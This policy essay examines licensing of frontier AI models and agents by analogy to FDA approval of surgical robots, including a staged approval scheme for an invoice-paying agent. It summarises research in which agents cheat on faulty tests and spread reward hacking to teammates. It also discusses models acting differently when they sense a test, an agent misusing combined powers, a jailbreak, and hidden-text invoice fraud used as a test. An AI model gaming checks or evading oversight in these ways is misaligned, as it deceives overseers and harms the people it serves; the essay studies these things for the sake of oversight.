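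### What a new general model has to pass

Developers test their own models and often release them in stages. Anthropic first gave Mythos, a model with strong hacking abilities, to selected users. It later released Fable to the public, with the same underlying capabilities but more safety filters, as Bove (2026) reports in *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*. Anthropic decided who got access at each stage and when to begin the next, much as OpenAI did with Dots.

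The US government took on a larger role in June 2026, when President Trump signed an executive order telling federal agencies to design a voluntary framework for the most capable models (Federal Register, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, 2026). A developer can ask whether a model it is building counts as a "covered frontier model". The director of the National Security Agency decides, using a classified test of hacking abilities. The developer can then let the government examine the model for up to 30 days before other trusted partners get it. An earlier draft allowed 90 days, and some in the industry wanted 14, according to BGR's *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026). The order states that it does not authorize a mandatory licence.

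Ten days later, the Commerce Department used export controls to bar foreign nationals from using Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5. The ban covered foreigners inside the United States, including Anthropic employees, so the company suspended both models for everyone. According to RANE (2026), a risk-analysis firm, Amazon had reportedly shown the government a jailbreak, a way around a model's safeguards. In late June the government let more than 100 American companies and federal agencies use Mythos again, and by 1 July Anthropic had restored both models.

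OpenAI limited its next release, GPT-5.6, to a small group of partners at the government's request. RANE reports that the company said this kind of process should not become the long-term default. The administration approved a broad launch in July.

Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* argues that the administration's framework for frontier AI is voluntary in name only. Writers with different politics agree. The Foundation for American Innovation's *What Should Be Done* (2026) calls it involuntary preapproval in practice, and Londoño's *The White House's Approach to Frontier AI* (2026) calls it "a licensing system in disguise". The administration finished the framework in early August but has not published it. Conner's *The Many Open Questions* (2026) asks which models it covers and who may read it. Makers of surgical robots, by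 contrast, can study the FDA's earlier decisions.

The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) warns that a voluntary framework can also leave gaps if major developers decline to take part, the criteria are too narrow or the review is too short to find the risks.

The White House Accord, a separate set of voluntary commitments, applies to Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX. Each company has agreed to form an internal safety team and hire an external auditor by 31 December 2026, according to The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*. By the same date, each will announce how it plans to introduce controls that, among other things, keep models from accessing computer systems "in unexpected ways". Minimum standards for those controls are due by 31 January 2027. Stan (2026) points out in *White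 House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* that the auditors have no deadline for finishing their work. None of the commitments with deadlines lets an auditor stop a release.

The European Union has binding rules for general-purpose AI models but does not approve the models in advance. Since 2 August 2026, the European Commission has been able to demand information, examine models and require corrections. It can fine a developer up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher, according to WSGR Data Advisor (2026). According to Channel Insider's *EU AI Act Enforcement Raises Compliance Stakes for Vendors and Partners*, developers of the most advanced models must also work to reduce risks such as large-scale cyberattacks and loss of control. Enforcement may be limited at first, since a report cited in Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office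 Actually Have?* found the AI Office's planned staff and budget inadequate.

All these rules concern the model or its developer. An agent could comply with them all and still pay the same bill twice each week, because nobody has to show that it does any particular job well.

### Proposals for an "FDA for AI"

In May 2026, White House economic adviser Kevin Hassett suggested that some future models should be released "after they've been proven safe, just like an FDA drug" (quoted by the advocacy group Encode). *An FDA for AI?* (Carpenter and Ezell, 2024) examines what such an approval system would need.

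Under approval regulation, a firm must test its product, and the regulator uses the results to decide whether the firm may go ahead. The two parts reinforce each other. A firm that needs permission has a reason to run more tests and to follow the regulator's methods. It also has a reason to behave well after approval, because it will need approval for its next product. A firm has much weaker reasons to do these things if nobody can use an audit to stop a release.

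Approval regulation works in medicine partly because the regulator can identify the products and the firms, observe the tests and measure the risks. Many drugs strain the liver, for instance, and researchers have good ways of measuring liver damage. Carpenter and Ezell think frontier AI fits these conditions badly. The product is hard to define, nobody can put probabilities on some of the harms, the harms may spread, and several companies may share the work. They conclude that simply copying the FDA would be a mistake, but that better tests and experience with other rules could solve some of the problems. *Certified Safe* (2024) is more favourable to approval regulation, though it also recommends putting other measures in place first.

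In *The AI Regulatory Commission*, Sunstein (2026) proposes a new agency, perhaps with five members. Sunstein would like it to be independent of the president but doubts the Supreme Court would allow that. The Trump administration has considered a body modelled on FINRA, which oversees American stockbrokers, according to Claims Journal's *US Considers Creating Finra-Like Watchdog to Vet Top AI Models* (2026).

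*The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) compares three detailed proposals that Congress now has. All three would create a regulator in the Commerce Department and let the government block dangerous models. The MONITOR Act would require approval before any advanced model's release. The SAFE AI Act, still a discussion draft, would put government evaluators inside AI companies and could limit how quickly a developer's models become more capable. Most of it would take effect only after 18 months, which Hashim and colleagues consider far too long. The FRONTIER Act would set no binding federal safety standards.

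### The case against a central gatekeeper

AEI, a free-market think tank, argues that a licensing regime could become a "competitive moat" around established companies. The Washington Examiner's *Trump should keep AI free from bureaucratic control* argues that an agency that fears blame for a harmful product will delay useful ones, including AI that could save patients' lives. Londoño, writing for the libertarian Cato Institute, adds that officials could punish companies they dislike.

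In *Who Should Govern Surgical AI?*, also for Cato, Singer (2026) rejects central approval even in surgery, whether by regulators or surgeons. Singer would rely on patients' choices, honest disclosure and competing organizations that evaluate products but cannot block them. Singer would also hold makers liable for defects and clinicians liable for the decisions they control.

Assigning liability to whoever had control is sensible, and it would help in cases where a surgeon could not have stopped the robot in time. But it has limits as a replacement for approval, because a company that caused $10 billion in damage might not be able to pay, and a victim can't sue without finding out which agent was responsible.

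The critics do accept some government control. Londoño thinks FDA-style approval is deeply flawed but still better than the White House's current approach, because a system set up by Congress would require public reasons and allow appeals. The left-leaning Center for American Progress wants Congress to let the president temporarily restrict a model, subject to disclosure and court review. Anthropic, which lost access to its own products in June, also thinks the government should be able to block unsafe deployments, according to Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear*. The larger disagreement is over whether a developer should need permission every time.

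### Unlimited uses, and people who never agreed

The FDA authorizes a surgical robot for stated operations, and its reviewers choose tests that fit those operations. A general agent might draft a contract and rewrite a payroll program on the same day, and testing it on the first task would give little evidence of how well it does the second.

Carpenter and Ezell point out that the law helped create the products the FDA regulates, through categories such as "investigational new drug". A law could similarly define an AI product as one agent with a fixed set of tools and a stated job. That definition would suit an agent that a company buys to pay its bills, but not a general assistant, which people buy because they don't know in advance what they will want it to do.

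Surgery and agent deployment also differ in who consents to the risk. A surgical patient bears most of the risk and signs a consent form. An agent's mistakes often harm people other than its user, such as a supplier whose bill goes unpaid or a stranger whose records the agent publishes. These people never saw a label and could not refuse, so Singer's reliance on informed choice does little to protect them.

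Surgery is a poor guide to protecting third parties, but regulators of cars and aircraft have long protected bystanders. Counting harm to third parties in an agent's supervised record could do the same. An agent that paid suppliers late would then be marked down, even if the delay helped its owner. The SAFE AI Act would also make developers liable when their models harm third parties through unintended actions.

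### Many copies of one agent

Suppose each of 1,000 surgeons has a 1 in 1,000 chance of seriously injuring a patient on any given day. Together they would injure about one patient a day. Now suppose 1,000 copies of an agent share a fault, and something sets it off on one day in 1,000. The average rate of harm is the same, but all 1,000 copies do harm on the same day. The fault would probably not show up in a three-month trial.

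Agents can also pick up bad behaviour from each other. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) reports 17 experiments with 20,111 agents. Each agent received a programming problem with one incorrect test that correct code would fail. The instructions forbade writing code just to satisfy the tests. An honest agent could submit correct code and fail, or stop and report the problem.

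In the first experiment, 7% of the agents working alone cheated. Vaid then put agents in teams that shared a record of everyone's code, with a label showing whether an automatic check had accepted it. When the record contained a teammate's accepted cheat, 94% of the agents who saw it cheated too, compared with 4% when the record contained only honest work.

An AI reviewer rejected all but one of 172 cheats, but 34% of the agents who then saw them in the record still cheated. Vaid suggests that an "accepted" label acts as permission and that the code itself shows agents a method that works. If so, rejecting a cheat removes the permission, but agents can still see the method.

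Vaid also built networks of 256 agents, each of which could see the work of six neighbours, and planted one cheater in each network. Agents with at least one cheating neighbour cheated 44% of the time, compared with 2% for the others. Three rounds after cheating first appeared, 30% of agents were cheating when the honest ones stayed silent, compared with 12% when they posted warnings.

It is less clear whether the habit of cheating lasts. In one experiment, 70% of agents that had seen a cheat accepted cheated again on a new problem in the same conversation, compared with 32% of those that started with an empty record. But in the large networks, all 3,055 agents followed the rule on the second problem.

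The results may not carry over to other work. Every task was a programming problem that honest code could not pass, Vaid planted the first cheat in most of the experiments, and about 80% of the agents used a single OpenAI model. The spread of cheating also depends on the model, since Claude Opus 5.5 never cheated and reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it could see an accepted cheat. But the study shows that an agent's good record working alone may not predict how it behaves in a team. An evaluator should test agents in groups, with a cheat already in the shared record.

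Being able to copy an AI agent has advantages too. Thousands of copies build up a record much faster than one surgeon can, and a developer can correct all of them on the same day. The developer can also give a new version to 1% of customers first, so that a shared fault affects fewer people before anyone finds it.

### Tests, hostile users and new versions

A language model might behave differently when it is being tested, unlike a bone mill, which cuts the same way whether or not an inspector is present. The model may recognize a test from tidy files or an invented company name, and developers have seen models remark on such clues in their written reasoning. If a model is more careful when it thinks someone is checking, its record under supervision will be better than its behavior without supervision.

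The best remedy is to collect the agent's track record on real work and give it no sign of which stage of approval it is in. For example, the agent could always use the same "pay" command, while separate software decided whether to send the payment or hold it for a person to review. The company could then hold a random tenth of payments and compare them with the rest. This would not catch a model that behaved well for months while waiting for a larger opportunity to misbehave, so the company would still need limits that the model can't change.

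Surgical regulation has hardly had to consider hostile users. Surgeons want their operations to succeed, but some users of AI agents want to commit fraud or break into a network. An ordinary failure rate is a poor measure of this danger. Even if only one request in a million gets past a model's safeguards, an attacker who finds that request can send it every day.

Hospital privileges offer a model for limiting who can use a powerful system. The government made a similar decision in June when it let selected companies and agencies use Mythos again. Bove reports that Anthropic has since said it will work with Amazon, Microsoft and Google on a common scale for the severity of jailbreaks. Identity checks would not work for downloadable models, which anyone can run in private.

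New versions of AI models also arrive much faster than new surgical robots. OpenAI previewed GPT-5.6 in June 2026 and was using GPT-6 Astra by September. A nine-month trial would produce a good record for a model the developer had already replaced.

A company doesn't have to adopt every new model. It can keep using the version it knows while the next one repeats the tests. Software can go through tests quickly, but some evidence still takes months to arrive. For example, a supplier might not complain about a missing payment for 60 days, however fast the computer is.

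### An agent that pays invoices

Despite these differences, the surgical approach can work well for an agent with a narrow job. Imagine a company that receives 5,000 invoices a month:

- 2,000 are for up to $500 and come from established suppliers. They average $200.
- 1,500 are for $500 to $2,000, also from established suppliers. They average $1,000.
- 500 are for more than $2,000, again from established suppliers. They average $20,000.
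- 1,000 come from new suppliers, or from suppliers whose bank details have changed.

The agent compares each invoice with the order and the delivery record. A payment is wrong if it goes to the wrong account, is for the wrong amount, repeats an earlier payment or covers goods that never arrived. An audit has shown that staff make about one wrong payment per 1,000 invoices, so the company wants the agent to do at least as well before it acts alone. All the numbers in this example are invented.

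| Stage | What the agent may do | Promotion | Demotion |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Shadow operation | Record what it would pay, while staff pay as usual | At most 4 wrong decisions in 10,000, and it stops all of 300 planted frauds | Not applicable |
| 2. Human approval | Prepare payments for an employee to approve | At most 4 wrong proposals in another 10,000, and the employee catches at least 90 of 100 planted errors | Any attempt to avoid approval |
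| 3. Capped payments | Pay up to $500 alone, to established suppliers, with a limit of $30,000 a day | At most 4 wrong payments in 10,000, and at most 4 wrong proposals in 10,000 invoices of $500 to $2,000 | 5 or more wrong payments in a month, or any attempt to exceed a limit |
| 4. Wider permission | Pay up to $2,000 alone, to established suppliers, with a limit of $120,000 a day | None | 2 or more wrong payments in a monthly sample of 350, or any attempt to exceed a limit |

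Four mistakes in 10,000 invoices are few enough to rule out a true error rate above 0.1%, at 95% confidence. An agent with a true rate of 0.02% would pass about 95% of the time, and one with a rate of 0.1% would pass 3% of the time. Only invoices that the agent decides to pay count towards the 10,000, because otherwise it could pass by referring everything to staff.

In the shadow stage, the company has to find out who was right when the agent and an employee disagree. A second employee examines every disagreement and 500 randomly chosen cases of agreement. Rechecking only the disagreements, as in Utah's pilot, would miss any mistake that both the agent and the first employee made.

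Testers whose job is to fool the agent create the planted frauds. One might be an invoice with hidden text stating that the supplier has a new bank account. Stopping all 300 shows that the agent misses fewer than about 1% of frauds like these, but it shows little about tricks the testers didn't think of. The company therefore puts the limits in its payment software, which blocks any payment to an unfamiliar account until an employee approves it, whatever the agent has decided.

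Stage 2 tests the employee as well as the agent. Someone who reviews 250 proposals per working day could easily tire and start approving them without checking. The company therefore adds 100 deliberately wrong payments to the proposals over the two months and cancels any that the employee approves. If the employee misses more than ten, the log of corrections is unreliable and the agent stays at stage 2.

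In Stage 3, the agent makes about 100 payments a day, worth $20,000 in total. Staff check each payment on the next working day. An agent that makes one wrong payment in 1,000 would lose its permission through bad luck in about 5% of months. If its error rate rose to one in 200, it would lose its permission in 97% of months.

By Stage 4 the agent makes 3,500 payments a month on its own, and staff check a tenth of them. This saves a lot of work, but staff notice problems later. If the agent began making one wrong payment in 200, a month's sample would lead to demotion only 52% of the time, so the agent could easily continue for a month or two, making 17 or 18 wrong payments each month.

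After the agent is demoted, an employee must approve its payments, so the company needs enough trained staff to approve another 175 payments a day. A company that had dismissed those staff would have trouble taking the agent's permission away, just as a surgeon who had forgotten how to replace a knee by hand would have trouble operating without the robot.

The company shouldn't add a fifth stage for the largest invoices. If the agent wrongly paid 0.1% of invoices, the expected monthly cost would be $1,500 for the medium-sized ones and $10,000 for the largest. Cutting the $10,000 to $1,500 would require an error rate of no more than 0.015%, and showing that the agent had achieved this would take 20,000 large invoices without a mistake. At 500 a month, that is more than three years, and the developer would have replaced the model several times by then. A person can read 25 large invoices a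 day, so the company should keep human approval for them.

Reaching Stage 4 takes at least nine months. When the developer offers a new model, the company tests it on stored invoices and new frauds, then runs it in shadow mode for two weeks while the old model keeps paying invoices. If the old model is no longer available, the agent goes back to Stage 2.

This arrangement protects one company, but many companies might buy the same agent. Suppose 10,000 of them have reached Stage 3 when an update makes the agent pay every invoice twice. The daily limit would hold each company's overpayment to $15,000, but together they could overpay up to $150 million a day. The developer would have to introduce updates gradually and compare results across its customers, and a regulator might reasonably require both.

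### An agent with no list of permissions

Now suppose the same company gives an agent full use of an office computer, with email, a web browser, and the company's files and bank account, and tells it to help run the business.

The company can still count tasks, but the count is much weaker evidence. If the agent completes 10,000 tasks of 1,000 different kinds, it has done each kind ten times on average. Ten successes in a row are compatible with a failure rate of up to 26%. Most of the recorded work will also be routine, while the most harmful mistakes are likely to come from tasks the agent has rarely or never done.

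Many tasks have no exact definition of failure. An invoice is either due or not, but two competent managers might disagree about whether the agent should have offered a customer a refund.

Shadow operation also fails, for the same reason it fails with a chatbot that interviews patients. The agent can't negotiate with a supplier without sending messages, and the supplier's replies depend on what it sends.

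Limits on single actions are also easier to get around when an agent has many powers. The invoice agent can pay established suppliers but can't add new ones. An unrestricted agent could add a supplier and then pay it, and each action would look normal on its own. Accountants avoid this problem by giving the two jobs to different people. A company could do the same with agents, but only by restricting what each one can do.

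The practical solution is to turn some of the agent's work into bounded jobs, each with its own tests and track record, and to require approval for everything else that could do serious harm. This preserves the surgical method but gives up much of what people want from a general agent. If most of the agent's work is new, either someone must approve many actions or the agent must act without a relevant track record.

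### What to license

A licence could cover the model, a deployment of it, or its operator. A deployment is a particular combination of model, tools, permissions and job. The operator is the organization or person that runs it.

| Licence for | Closest surgical equivalent | What it could control | What it would miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| The model | None | Dangerous abilities, such as hacking, whatever the job | Whether an agent does a particular job well |
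| The deployment | FDA authorization for an intended use | Mistakes in a stated job | Someone using the same model for another purpose |
| The operator | A surgeon's hospital privileges | Careless supervision and some hostile users | A fault that every operator's copy shares |

The MONITOR Act would license models. Of the three kinds of licence, only this one could stop a dangerous downloadable model before it spread, because a criminal with a private copy would not apply for a deployment or operator licence. But licensing models would be a clumsy way to make sure that an agent sends invoices to the right account.

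Some proposals would license developers instead. Wilkins (2026), in *Democrats Considering Crackdown That Would Require Government Permission to Train AI Models*, describes a bill from Senator Bernie Sanders and others that would require AI companies to get a permit to work on advanced AI. Such a permit would address dangers during development, before there is a deployment to examine. But a good developer can still build a bad agent, and a small company can build a harmful one with someone else's model.

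A deployment licence is closest to the surgical model and would suit the invoice agent. A regulator could not examine every company's version, but it could approve a standard invoice agent with fixed tools and maximum limits, just as the FDA authorizes a type of robot rather than each machine. Each company would then decide how much autonomy to give the agent within those limits, as hospitals do. Requiring a licence for an agent that sorts holiday photographs would make little sense, so the government could require licences only for work where mistakes are serious and hard to reverse, such as moving large sums or controlling a power station.

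Operator licences make sense where the user's skill or intentions matter most. A security firm might need one to use a model with its hacking safeguards removed, and it could lose the licence if it let outsiders use the model. For an agent that pays ordinary invoices, an annual audit of the company's records would probably be enough.

With several licences, each party might assume that another had checked for a problem. Singer's rule about liability could help. If the agent paid a fraudster, the model's developer might be responsible for a weakness it had concealed, the agent's seller for leaving out a limit on new accounts, and the company for switching such a limit off.
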